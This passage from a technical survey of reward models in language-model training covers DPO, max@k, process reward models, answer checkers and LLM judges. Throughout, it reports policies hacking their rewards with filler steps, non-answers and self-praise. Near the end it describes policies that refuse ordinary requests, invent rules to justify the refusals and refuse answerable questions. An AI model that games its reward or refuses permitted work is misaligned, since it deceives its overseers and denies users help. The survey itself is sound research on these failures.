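| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO after imitation | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The number of updates doesn't explain the gap, because DPO and online DPO after imitation took equally many. Reward variance doesn't explain it either, because online DPO uses only which summaries ranked first and last. Generating summaries for nearly three times as many posts hardly helped, so a larger training set isn't the reason. Online DPO still improved on DPO when all the human-style comparisons came from a single policy, which counts against the idea that reward models benefit more from varied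 data.

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues' tests did not rule out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a network needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge well than to write well. Training against the judge then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In their maze example, a judge needs to learn only that a route should reach the goal without crossing walls, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point.

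In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, and that much larger ones selected no better. They also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging a summary became as hard as writing one. With summaries of only two words, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a gain of nearly ten points for full summaries. When ROUGE against a hidden reference summary defined quality, online DPO didn't improve the score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352.

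The ROUGE result is weaker support for the explanation than it looks, because a reward model that can't see the reference summary is bound to be inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would fail to help even if the explanation were wrong. The main results are stronger evidence, but they come from fairly mild optimization. The reward model ranked 25 answers from a policy that stayed fixed while generating them, which is closer to best-of-N than to a long PPO run. These results show that a learned reward can be worth training on, but not how long that training can safely continue.

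### Reinforcement learning before reranking

In *WebGPT*, training the policy with PPO before reranking its answers added little to reranking alone. The researchers suggest that this was because both steps optimized the same reward model, which PPO in particular could easily overoptimize, and because PPO had made the policy's answers less varied. Less variety limits what reranking can do, since it can't improve on candidates that are all alike.

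The loss of variety can hurt even when the scores are reliable. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, using the share of tests a program passed as the reward. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the model's success rate with one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. On a second benchmark, the one-attempt rate rose from 21.1% to 26.8% and the 128-attempt rate fell from 51.0% to 49.3%.

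Training can raise the average success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many, because a model that rarely solves a problem in one attempt may still be likely to solve it at least once in many. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 40% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. The average success rate with one attempt more than doubles, from 20.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the model is practically certain to solve the first problem before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 72% to 12%.

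One remedy is to train for max@k, the expected highest reward among $k$ answers, instead of the average reward. For each answer, the method takes the highest reward in every group of $k$ sampled answers that includes it, then averages these maxima.

Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $k = 2$. Max@2 scores each answer by averaging the higher reward in each of its three pairs, which gives 0.7, 0.57, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean of these scores leaves pushes of +0.13, 0, −0.07 and −0.07. The two worst answers get the same push because the higher reward is 0.7 when either is paired with the first answer, 0.5 with the second, and 0.3 when they are paired together. Ordinary policy gradient would push the second answer up, and would push the fourth down harder than the third.

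Bagirov and colleagues extended this method to updates that reuse answers from a slightly older policy. After one pass through the training data, the best of 128 attempts passed an average of 71.8% of tests on CodeContests, up from 71.0% before training. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the figure rose from 61.9% to 71.0%. Single-attempt performance also improved on both.

Max@k training had a modest advantage over ordinary GRPO. With the same number of passes and updates, GRPO reached 70.1% on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, it reached 60.8%, compared with 61.6% for max@k training. After four passes, GRPO reached 62.7% on LiveCodeBench, up from 59.8% for the untrained model, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce what a reranker can gain.

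The rewards in all these experiments came from tests, so the program with the highest reward in a group had passed the most tests. A learned reward model often gives its highest score to an answer it overrates, and max@k training would mainly raise the probability of that answer.

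## Step-level reward models in mathematical reasoning

A reward model can score a solution to a mathematics problem as a whole or step by step. With step scores, a reranker usually ranks solutions by the lowest score, the product of the scores or the last score, whereas reinforcement learning adds the scores up. A solution padded with extra steps can therefore receive the highest total in training even if a reranker would place it last.

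### Scoring whole solutions and single steps

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution reaches the right final answer. Developers sample solutions from a language model, compare each final answer with the known one, and train the reward model on the results. If it gives a solution the score $r$, between 0 and 1, and the label $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

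$$-\,c\log r-(1-c)\log(1-r).$$

The loss on a wrong solution is 2.30 if the model scores it 0.9, and 0.11 if the model scores it 0.1. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the model's scores have a fixed scale.

A process reward model reads the problem and the solution so far, and returns a score after each step. It is usually trained with the same loss, but needs a label for every step. Human annotators labeled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used public dataset. Because human labels are expensive, many developers have a language model continue the solution from a given step several times, and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correctness labels, which record whether the step itself is right, from value labels, which record how likely the step is to lead to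 the right answer.

Step labels based on final answers can often be wrong about the step itself. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) generated eight continuations from each step and labeled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If a step contains a mistake that the solver repairs one time in ten, this rule labels it correct 57% of the time. If a step is sound but the solver finishes the problem only 5% of the time, the rule labels it incorrect 66% of the time. An empty remark such as "let us continue" hardly changes the solver's chances, so it tends to get the same label as the step before it. Training on these labels therefore does little to make a process reward model score padding low.

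### Adding up the step scores

Let $r_1,\dots,r_K$ be the scores of a solution's $K$ steps. A reranker typically orders solutions by

$$\min_k r_k,\qquad \prod_k r_k \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_K.$$

The method of combining step scores can matter very little. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared using the last step's score with using the product of all step scores in best-of-8 on four policies, and the average accuracies never differed by more than one percentage point.

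Policy gradient normally credits step $k$ with the total from that step onward, $r_k+r_{k+1}+\dots+r_K$. Gao, Xu and colleagues show what this did to one policy's answer to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. The answer opened with five headings, from "Understand pattern" to "Solve", which scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. If 100 filler steps scoring 0.13 follow the first five, the combined scores are:

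| Way of combining the scores | Five opening steps | With 100 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Product | 0.80 | practically 0 |
| Last step | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 4.78 | 17.78 |

The reward model gave the filler low scores, but even a low positive score adds to the total. The policy's actual answer scored 146.42, so it must have had at least 147 steps, because no step can score more than 1.

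The opening steps show a different error. They contain no mathematics, but their lowest score is 0.93, so ranking by the minimum score wouldn't have caught them either.

The sum also depends on where zero lies on the scale. Subtracting 1 from every score wouldn't change a ranking by the minimum or the last score, but it would change each filler step's contribution to the sum from 0.13 to -0.87. Summing therefore favors longer solutions when step scores are positive and shorter ones when they are negative, regardless of their content.

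### Outcome and process scores in PPO

Havrilla and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO with only a reward model made performance worse. Gao, Xu and colleagues later studied systematically whether outcome and process scores could add anything to a correctness reward. They ran PPO on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, rewarding a correct final answer in every run and adding a learned reward model's scores in some. The correctness reward had a weight of 5 and the learned scores a weight of 1, so 39 filler steps scored at 0.13 each would add more reward than a correct answer.

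The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every point, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correctness and outcome scores | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Correctness and process scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
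| Correctness and process scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correctness and process scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correctness and process scores with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Outcome scores made almost no difference in training. The paper suggests that an estimate of correctness adds nothing when training already has the exact result. The same estimate is useful for reranking answers to new problems, where the correct answer isn't known. Reward hacking therefore isn't needed to explain this part of the gap between reranking and training.

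Training with process scores left the policy less accurate than before. The number of steps and the length of the answers both rose sharply, as expected from the summed objective. Standardizing the process scores only delayed the decline in greedy accuracy, which was 29.66% after two epochs and 12.36% after five.

### How Clip and Delta bound the return

The first correction, Clip, replaces each score with

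$$\min(r_k-\eta,\,0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the five opening steps in the example each get 0 and each filler step gets −0.77. No solution can total more than zero, so adding steps can't raise the total above that of a solution whose steps all pass the threshold.

Delta instead subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score:

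$$\tilde r_k=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K.\end{cases}$$

When the rewards are added, every score after the first cancels, leaving a total of $r_1$. In the example, the total is 0.98 with or without the 100 filler steps. Similarly, the rewards from a later step $k$ onward add up to $r_k$, so PPO credits each step before the last with its own score plus the correctness reward.

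The last step gets only the correctness reward, so writing another step still earns slightly more credit than finishing, although the extra credit no longer accumulates. Applying Clip first removes this advantage because it leaves no score above zero. That may be why the combination gave the best greedy accuracy.

Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested simpler corrections on solutions they had deliberately padded. When they subtracted a penalty for each step, or divided the scores by the number of steps, solutions with some kinds of repetition could still score higher than the original.

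Combining Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the benefit over the correctness reward alone was small. Across six Qwen policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, greedy accuracy on MATH changed by −0.42 to +0.86 points. With 5,000 test questions, each of these differences could easily be due to chance. The sampling results are better evidence of a modest gain because accuracy improved for all six policies, by 0.41 to 1.84 points.

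### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding process rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar view while developing a much larger reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Finally, according to the paper, a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training pipeline.

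The team still considered process reward models good at reranking a policy's top answers and guiding search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the models' advantage was too small to justify the extra computation. The first two difficulties also affect reranking, so the two uses differ in reward hacking and the extra computation. The team's account includes no measurements and doesn't rule out that the approach could work.

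*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate process reward models gave little or no benefit even when used only to rerank answers from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They could do worse than taking the most common final answer. Such a reranker may have less to correct when the policy has been trained heavily on problems with checkable answers.

### Training on the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used it both to rerank answers and as a training reward. When it chose among 1,024 answers from a DeepSeek policy, accuracy on MATH was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for majority voting. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the reward model's step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five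 mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

They attribute the failure to summation and propose a minimum-based alternative. Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. Every step up to and including $w$ gets $r_w$ as its credit, and later steps get zero. The implementation approximates this by giving each step the reward

$$r_k^*=\frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_k,$$

and then adding up these rewards in the usual way. At the paper's temperature $T=0.1$, the five opening steps from the earlier example total 0.95, and adding the 100 filler steps lowers the total to 0.13.

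With this change, training on process scores alone reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for the correctness reward alone. Training on process scores also took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Adding correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a 40-problem test where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the three methods' averages were within a point of each other. Two other starting policies also did best with mixed rewards, so the benefit doesn't depend on AMC23 alone.

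Replacing the sum with the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With process scores alone, accuracy fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or nothing. This kind of process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless first step can't reflect that no solution follows. Such answers do little harm to a reranker as long as the base policy rarely writes them.

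The researchers saw two other kinds of reward hacking. When step scores were summed, a policy could learn to plan without solving the problem, because planning steps scored highly and solution steps risked containing errors. In the other kind, the policy put its whole solution into a single step because an unsuitable baseline penalized answers with more steps, even when their process rewards were equal. A developer could therefore mistakenly blame the reward model for a fault in the training algorithm.

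### Equal rerankers with different training results

Gadetsky and colleagues made an even closer comparison between two process reward models with the same architecture, trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One was trained on the human labels, and the other without any labels for steps or final answers. To train the second model, they gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct several solutions with proposed marks for correct and incorrect steps. The probabilities Qwen assigned to those marks were used to score each proposed location of the first error, and the reward model learned to propose locations that scored well.

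In best-of-8 selection, the reward model trained on human labels averaged 60.0% on three mathematics tests, and the unsupervised one averaged 60.1%. This comparison was not very sensitive, since all ten process reward models tested averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. The two differed greatly when used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues. The policy collapsed in under 50 iterations with the human-labeled reward model, but it completed training with the unsupervised one and finished at an average of 54.3%, compared with 52.6% for training on correctness alone.

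The human-labeled model gave empty or nearly empty answers a reward of about 0.65. To find out why, the researchers trained a third model by supervised learning on labels produced by the unsupervised model. A policy trained against this third model did not learn to write empty answers, but it did learn to put a full solution into one long step. The kind of reward hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on how the reward model learned from them.

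When Qwen2.5-7B was trained against the unsupervised reward model, it began hacking the reward around iteration 100. It wrote one correct opening step, which could score as high as 0.99, and then stopped. Because the reward was the minimum of the step scores, adding steps could lower it but never raise it.

Adding correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't reliably help, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues found. With the human-labeled model, all three policies still collapsed, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also reports collapse within 30 to 40 steps for Qwen3-1.7B-Base when three process reward models supplied the rewards without answer labels. With one of them, which Cheng and colleagues had trained, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% before falling to zero.

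### Rewarding progress

Another way to remove the reward for padding is to change what a step score measures. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding the change in the likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer. Let $V_k$ be that likelihood after step $k$, and $V_0$ the likelihood before the first step. The reward for step $k$ is $V_k-V_{k-1}$, and the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k-V_{k-1})=V_K-V_0.$$

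If a solution raises the likelihood from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, its two steps earn 0.3 and 0.4. A correct but useless step between them earns zero, as would a hundred such steps, and the total cannot exceed 1. These properties limit padding, but the total will still be too high if the estimate of $V_K$ is too high for a persuasive wrong answer.

The paper measures the likelihood under a separate "prover" policy that continues the solution from each point. If the policy being trained almost never solves a problem, its chances may stay close to zero even after a useful step, so they give little information about progress. A different prover may make better use of the step. Even a prover weaker than the policy can help, according to the paper's theory and experiments. Search guided by these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than search with outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times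 as compute-efficient.

### Step scores alongside correctness

Most of the encouraging results from 2026 use correctness as the main reward and give step scores a smaller role. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, because GRPO then has no differences in correctness to learn from. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH prompts.

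They first show that combining step scores in a bounded way isn't enough to prevent exploitation. When they replaced the correctness reward with the product of the step scores, the small policy reached only 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO. Padding can't raise a product when every score is below 1, so the policy must have found other errors to exploit. The same change lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter policy by less than a point.

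Scoring the answers with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, confirmed the hacking. Answers from the policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. Answers from the VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Fewer than 2% of either policy's answers earned the correctness reward in this comparison, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not mean more correct answers.

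VeriGate raised the small policy's MATH-500 accuracy to 41.6% and its average over six tests from 24.8% to 27.8%. Much of the average gain came from AMC problems. A variant of GRPO without process scores did better on MATH-500, at 44.4%.

VeriGate seems to need limits on when the scores apply. For each step, the method adds that step's score to all later ones, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If every step in a five-step solution scores 0.9, the totals fall from 4.5 at the first step to 0.9 at the last, so earlier steps get more credit for identical scores. Using this signal on every prompt, without the correctness reward, lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 34.0%.

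*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) instead adds process scores on every prompt but removes the average bonus for wrong answers. The method averages the scores over short groups of steps and deducts for abrupt changes. It then subtracts from each wrong answer's score the average score of the wrong answers to the same prompt, while correct answers keep their full process score. One fluent but incorrect solution scored 0.736 when the average was 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093 before weighting.

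Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with eight answers per prompt, reached an average accuracy of 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023 over ten random seeds. An outcome-only method reached 69.7% and 52.0% with twice as many answers per prompt.

The researchers argue that subtracting the average reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every answer, but they subtract it only from wrong answers. This widens the gap between right and wrong answers and strengthens the correctness signal, so some of the improvement may come from that stronger signal rather than from information about individual steps.

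Another option is to use step scores early in training and then phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on video-editing agents, which make a long series of tool calls instead of writing a solution. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often never delivered a result. It ran out of room in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% with outcome-only training. When the weight was reduced to zero during training, the average score on three kinds of task was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome-only training. On a fourth, called Fine Cut, the agent improved by 0.141 over its starting score, compared with 0.050 without process rewards.

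## Learned answer checkers in reinforcement learning

A learned answer checker decides whether a policy's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer. Training a policy against such a checker can fail, even though the checker's task looks much easier than judging a whole solution or scoring its steps. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a checker until it was clearly more accurate on ordinary answers, but the policy they trained against it collapsed.

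### Rules, generative checkers and discriminative checkers

A rule-based checker compares two mathematical expressions using hand-written rules. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a right one written in an unexpected form. For example, if the known answer is π/4 and the policy writes 45°, the checker may reject it even though the angles are equal.

A generative checker is a language model that reads both answers, writes some reasoning and then gives a verdict. A discriminative checker is also a language model, but it gives the verdict directly. Both can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers.

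Huang and colleagues measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. They built a test set of 8,000 answers from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

Three rule-based checkers averaged more than 99% precision on answers from a strong reasoning model. The paper's main recall figure is 86%, meaning that the rules missed 14% of correct answers. This matches the average for the simplest checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two can interpret mathematical notation and missed about 7% and 8%.

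Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. It was lower still outside mathematics, where one of the two better checkers missed 53% of correct answers on a dataset that includes physics and finance. High precision isn't guaranteed either, since *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that realistic programming errors can make rule-based checkers accept whole classes of wrong answers.

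A hybrid checker applies the rules first and passes only the rejected answers to a language model. In the static test, this raised recall by about three points and kept average precision at about 98%. But the design offers no protection against nonsensical answers, because they always fail the rules and the language model's verdict on them is final.

### The fine-tuned checker

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, using GRPO with no KL penalty. One run checked answers with rules alone. Another combined rules with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specifically trained as a checker. For a third run, they fine-tuned that small model on about 20,000 of its own responses whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. They also tried General-Verifier, a generative checker that another team had fine-tuned.

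The table gives each model's precision and recall on answers the rules had rejected, along with the policy's best average on six mathematics tests. The starting policy averaged 41.0.

| Checker used in training | Precision | Recall | Best policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | n/a | n/a | 55.0 |
| Rules and untrained model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
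| Rules and General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

The hybrid with the untrained model beat the rules alone by 2.3 points, so rejecting correct answers does seem to hold training back. Fine-tuning the same model wiped out most of that gain. The 55.6 also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so it doesn't reflect what happened after about 450 iterations, when the reward surged and the policy's accuracy on the tests collapsed. The policy had largely stopped solving problems and was writing isolated symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checker accepted.

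The training reward alone would have suggested a large improvement. To check whether the answers were actually correct, the researchers sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, had the policy answer them, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the known ones. GPT-4o's verdicts were not used in training, so the policy was not rewarded for fooling it. The two measures stayed close until about iteration 450, after which the training reward rose and the score from GPT-4o fell steeply.

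The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the measures diverged at about iteration 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On the broader science questions, they diverged after about 200 iterations. That policy scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, slightly below its 36.4 before training and well below the 41.4 with rules alone.

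General-Verifier was also generative and fine-tuned, and it was more accurate than the checker that failed, but the hybrid that used it gave the best results on both of these datasets. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always ruin a checker, and accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. However, the static test could not show which of the two fine-tuned checkers would fail during reinforcement learning.

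### Why the static test missed the flaw

Every answer in the static test was a language model's attempt to solve the problem. The checker was fooled by answers that made no attempt, which ordinary models almost never write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, searched 174,760 answers from a small Qwen policy for 14 kinds of non-answer and found 19 examples. At that rate, a test with 2,000 answers has about a one in five chance of containing any.

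Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 30% of non-answers, and rejects all other wrong answers. If a policy is right half the time and gives a non-answer once in 10,000 attempts, the checker's precision is 99.99%. If training raises non-answers to 90% of attempts and leaves only 5% correct, the same checker's precision falls to 16%.

Using this checker once to choose which of the original policy's answers to imitate would do almost no harm, because fewer than one in 10,000 accepted answers would be a non-answer. Huang and colleagues measured the checker's classification accuracy but did not test this use or reranking. Because the checker needs the known answer, it couldn't rerank responses to questions whose answers aren't known.

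A direct test of the checkers paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of non-answer. Fine-tuning raised the small model's acceptance of answers that contained only symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%, and of answers that opened with a claim to be correct from 21.7% to 35.0%. It lowered acceptance of meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy still learned to exploit this weakness.

### Why a discriminative checker held up

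xVerify, a discriminative checker, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six main kinds of non-answer. Huang and colleagues then used its 3-billion-parameter version in a hybrid for training. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at the end of the run, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other checkers.

They suggest two reasons. A generative checker writes reasoning before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. Training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may also teach a model to ignore superficial features of the text. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and this version of xVerify was also twice the size of the checker that failed.

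Large size can't explain why xVerify resisted exploitation, because the version Lyu and colleagues used has only 0.5 billion parameters, and no policy exploited it in any of their runs. Its training data could still be the reason. Their audit also shows that generative checkers vary widely in robustness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one trivial non-answer on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prompt, never accepted it. Developers therefore can't infer a checker's robustness from its size or type and have to test the particular model.

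### Flaws that a policy never finds

The untrained checker accepted almost a quarter of the symbol-only answers, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the flaw.

Lyu and colleagues have a more specific account, based on how often the policy earns a reward for each kind of non-answer. If the policy samples $N$ answers per step and writes a given kind of non-answer with probability $p$, and the checker accepts that kind with probability $f$, the expected number of rewarded examples per step is

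$$N\,p\,f.$$

They call this the flaw's exposure. With 256 answers per step and an acceptance rate of 60%, a non-answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts earns about five rewards in 300 steps. One that appears in 4% of attempts earns 300 rewards in about 50 steps. In their main experiment, exploitation took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded examples.

The researchers' small policy wrote too few non-answers to exploit any flaws in the checkers, so they planted some in its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then trained it with GRPO against seven checkers. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In the three runs without planted examples, it exploited no flaws.

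Two of the seven checkers were Huang and colleagues' small model before and after fine-tuning. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original version in one. The original version therefore also had flaws that a policy with 1.5 billion parameters could exploit if it wrote the right non-answers often enough.

A stronger policy will not necessarily exploit a learned checker more, because it may write fewer non-answers to begin with. But exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted non-answer is often the only rewarded answer in its group. GRPO therefore reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly as it would have on an easy problem. Developers usually give stronger policies harder problems, which recreates that condition. Stronger policies also write more correct answers that the rules reject, so developers have more reason to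 add a learned checker. They may also write persuasive wrong answers that none of these probes contain.

Fixing the known flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the non-answer the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different non-answer only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Adversarial training, which teaches a scorer to reject such answers, has the same problem.

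In a more controlled experiment, some flaws went unexploited for a whole run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, but the policy began exploiting it between steps 68 and 478 in six runs and never exploited it in the other two. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training, perhaps because rewarding good answers also made the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly.

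### Judges without a known answer

Many tasks have no known answer, so developers ask a language model to judge the response without one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) did this with GSM8K problems, hiding the known answers from the judges to see what training would do. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

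| Judge | Judge's AUC before training | Share of answers accepted | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Training the same policy on the known answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points in a separate test on 500 problems. The static measure, AUC, was informative in this case. Across 12 pairs of judge and policy, judges with higher AUCs generally ended up accepting fewer additional wrong answers (a correlation of −0.69). But even the best of these judges gave the policy no lasting improvement. AUC also mixes answers to different problems, so it doesn't measure reranking.

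The wrong solutions that the checker accepted were mostly fluent, with an error somewhere. In one, every step was right except the final sum. Testing the checker only on obvious nonsense would not reveal this weakness.

Static agreement was much less informative for open-ended requests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. Some of the judges reasoned before scoring. Of those, some had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and others had learned by reinforcement learning alone. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

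| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught from gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, yet one led to ordinary reward hacking and the other to very high gold scores. Liu and colleagues measured agreement but not reranking, so the table doesn't show which judge would have picked the best of several answers.

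When the researchers read the answers of a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it earned its high scores by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule to justify the refusal and then praising its own response. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this behavior didn't help. The same policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If the researchers had relied on the gold score alone, they would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

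An overly cautious judge can also make the policy trained against it overly cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that learned to refuse questions they could answer, because the judge tended to reject answers of that kind. Using several judges together didn't remove the problem.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the development team's first training recipe improved the policy early and then collapsed as the policy exploited a generative reward model. With the final recipe, the policy's ratings rose throughout training. The team penalized long answers. It also had the reward model compare pairs of answers, because the model's scores for single answers used only about a quarter of the available range.

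### Rubric scorers

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to each prompt, such as "mentions the main side effects". A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models formed a separate panel.

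On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited during training, all three panel members rejected 39% at first and 65% later. For GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. Training therefore concentrated on the weaker judge's mistakes, which had looked fairly minor when averaged over the untrained policy's answers.

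Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalized errors or other unwanted content. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement on criteria rather than reranking, and they note that their evidence about the rubric weights is correlational.

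Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used rubric judges for both selection and training in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Best-of-N selection among four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single answer, and selection among 40 raised it by 17.2. However, the judge used the same rubric as the final grader, and such a rubric would not be available for a user's new question.

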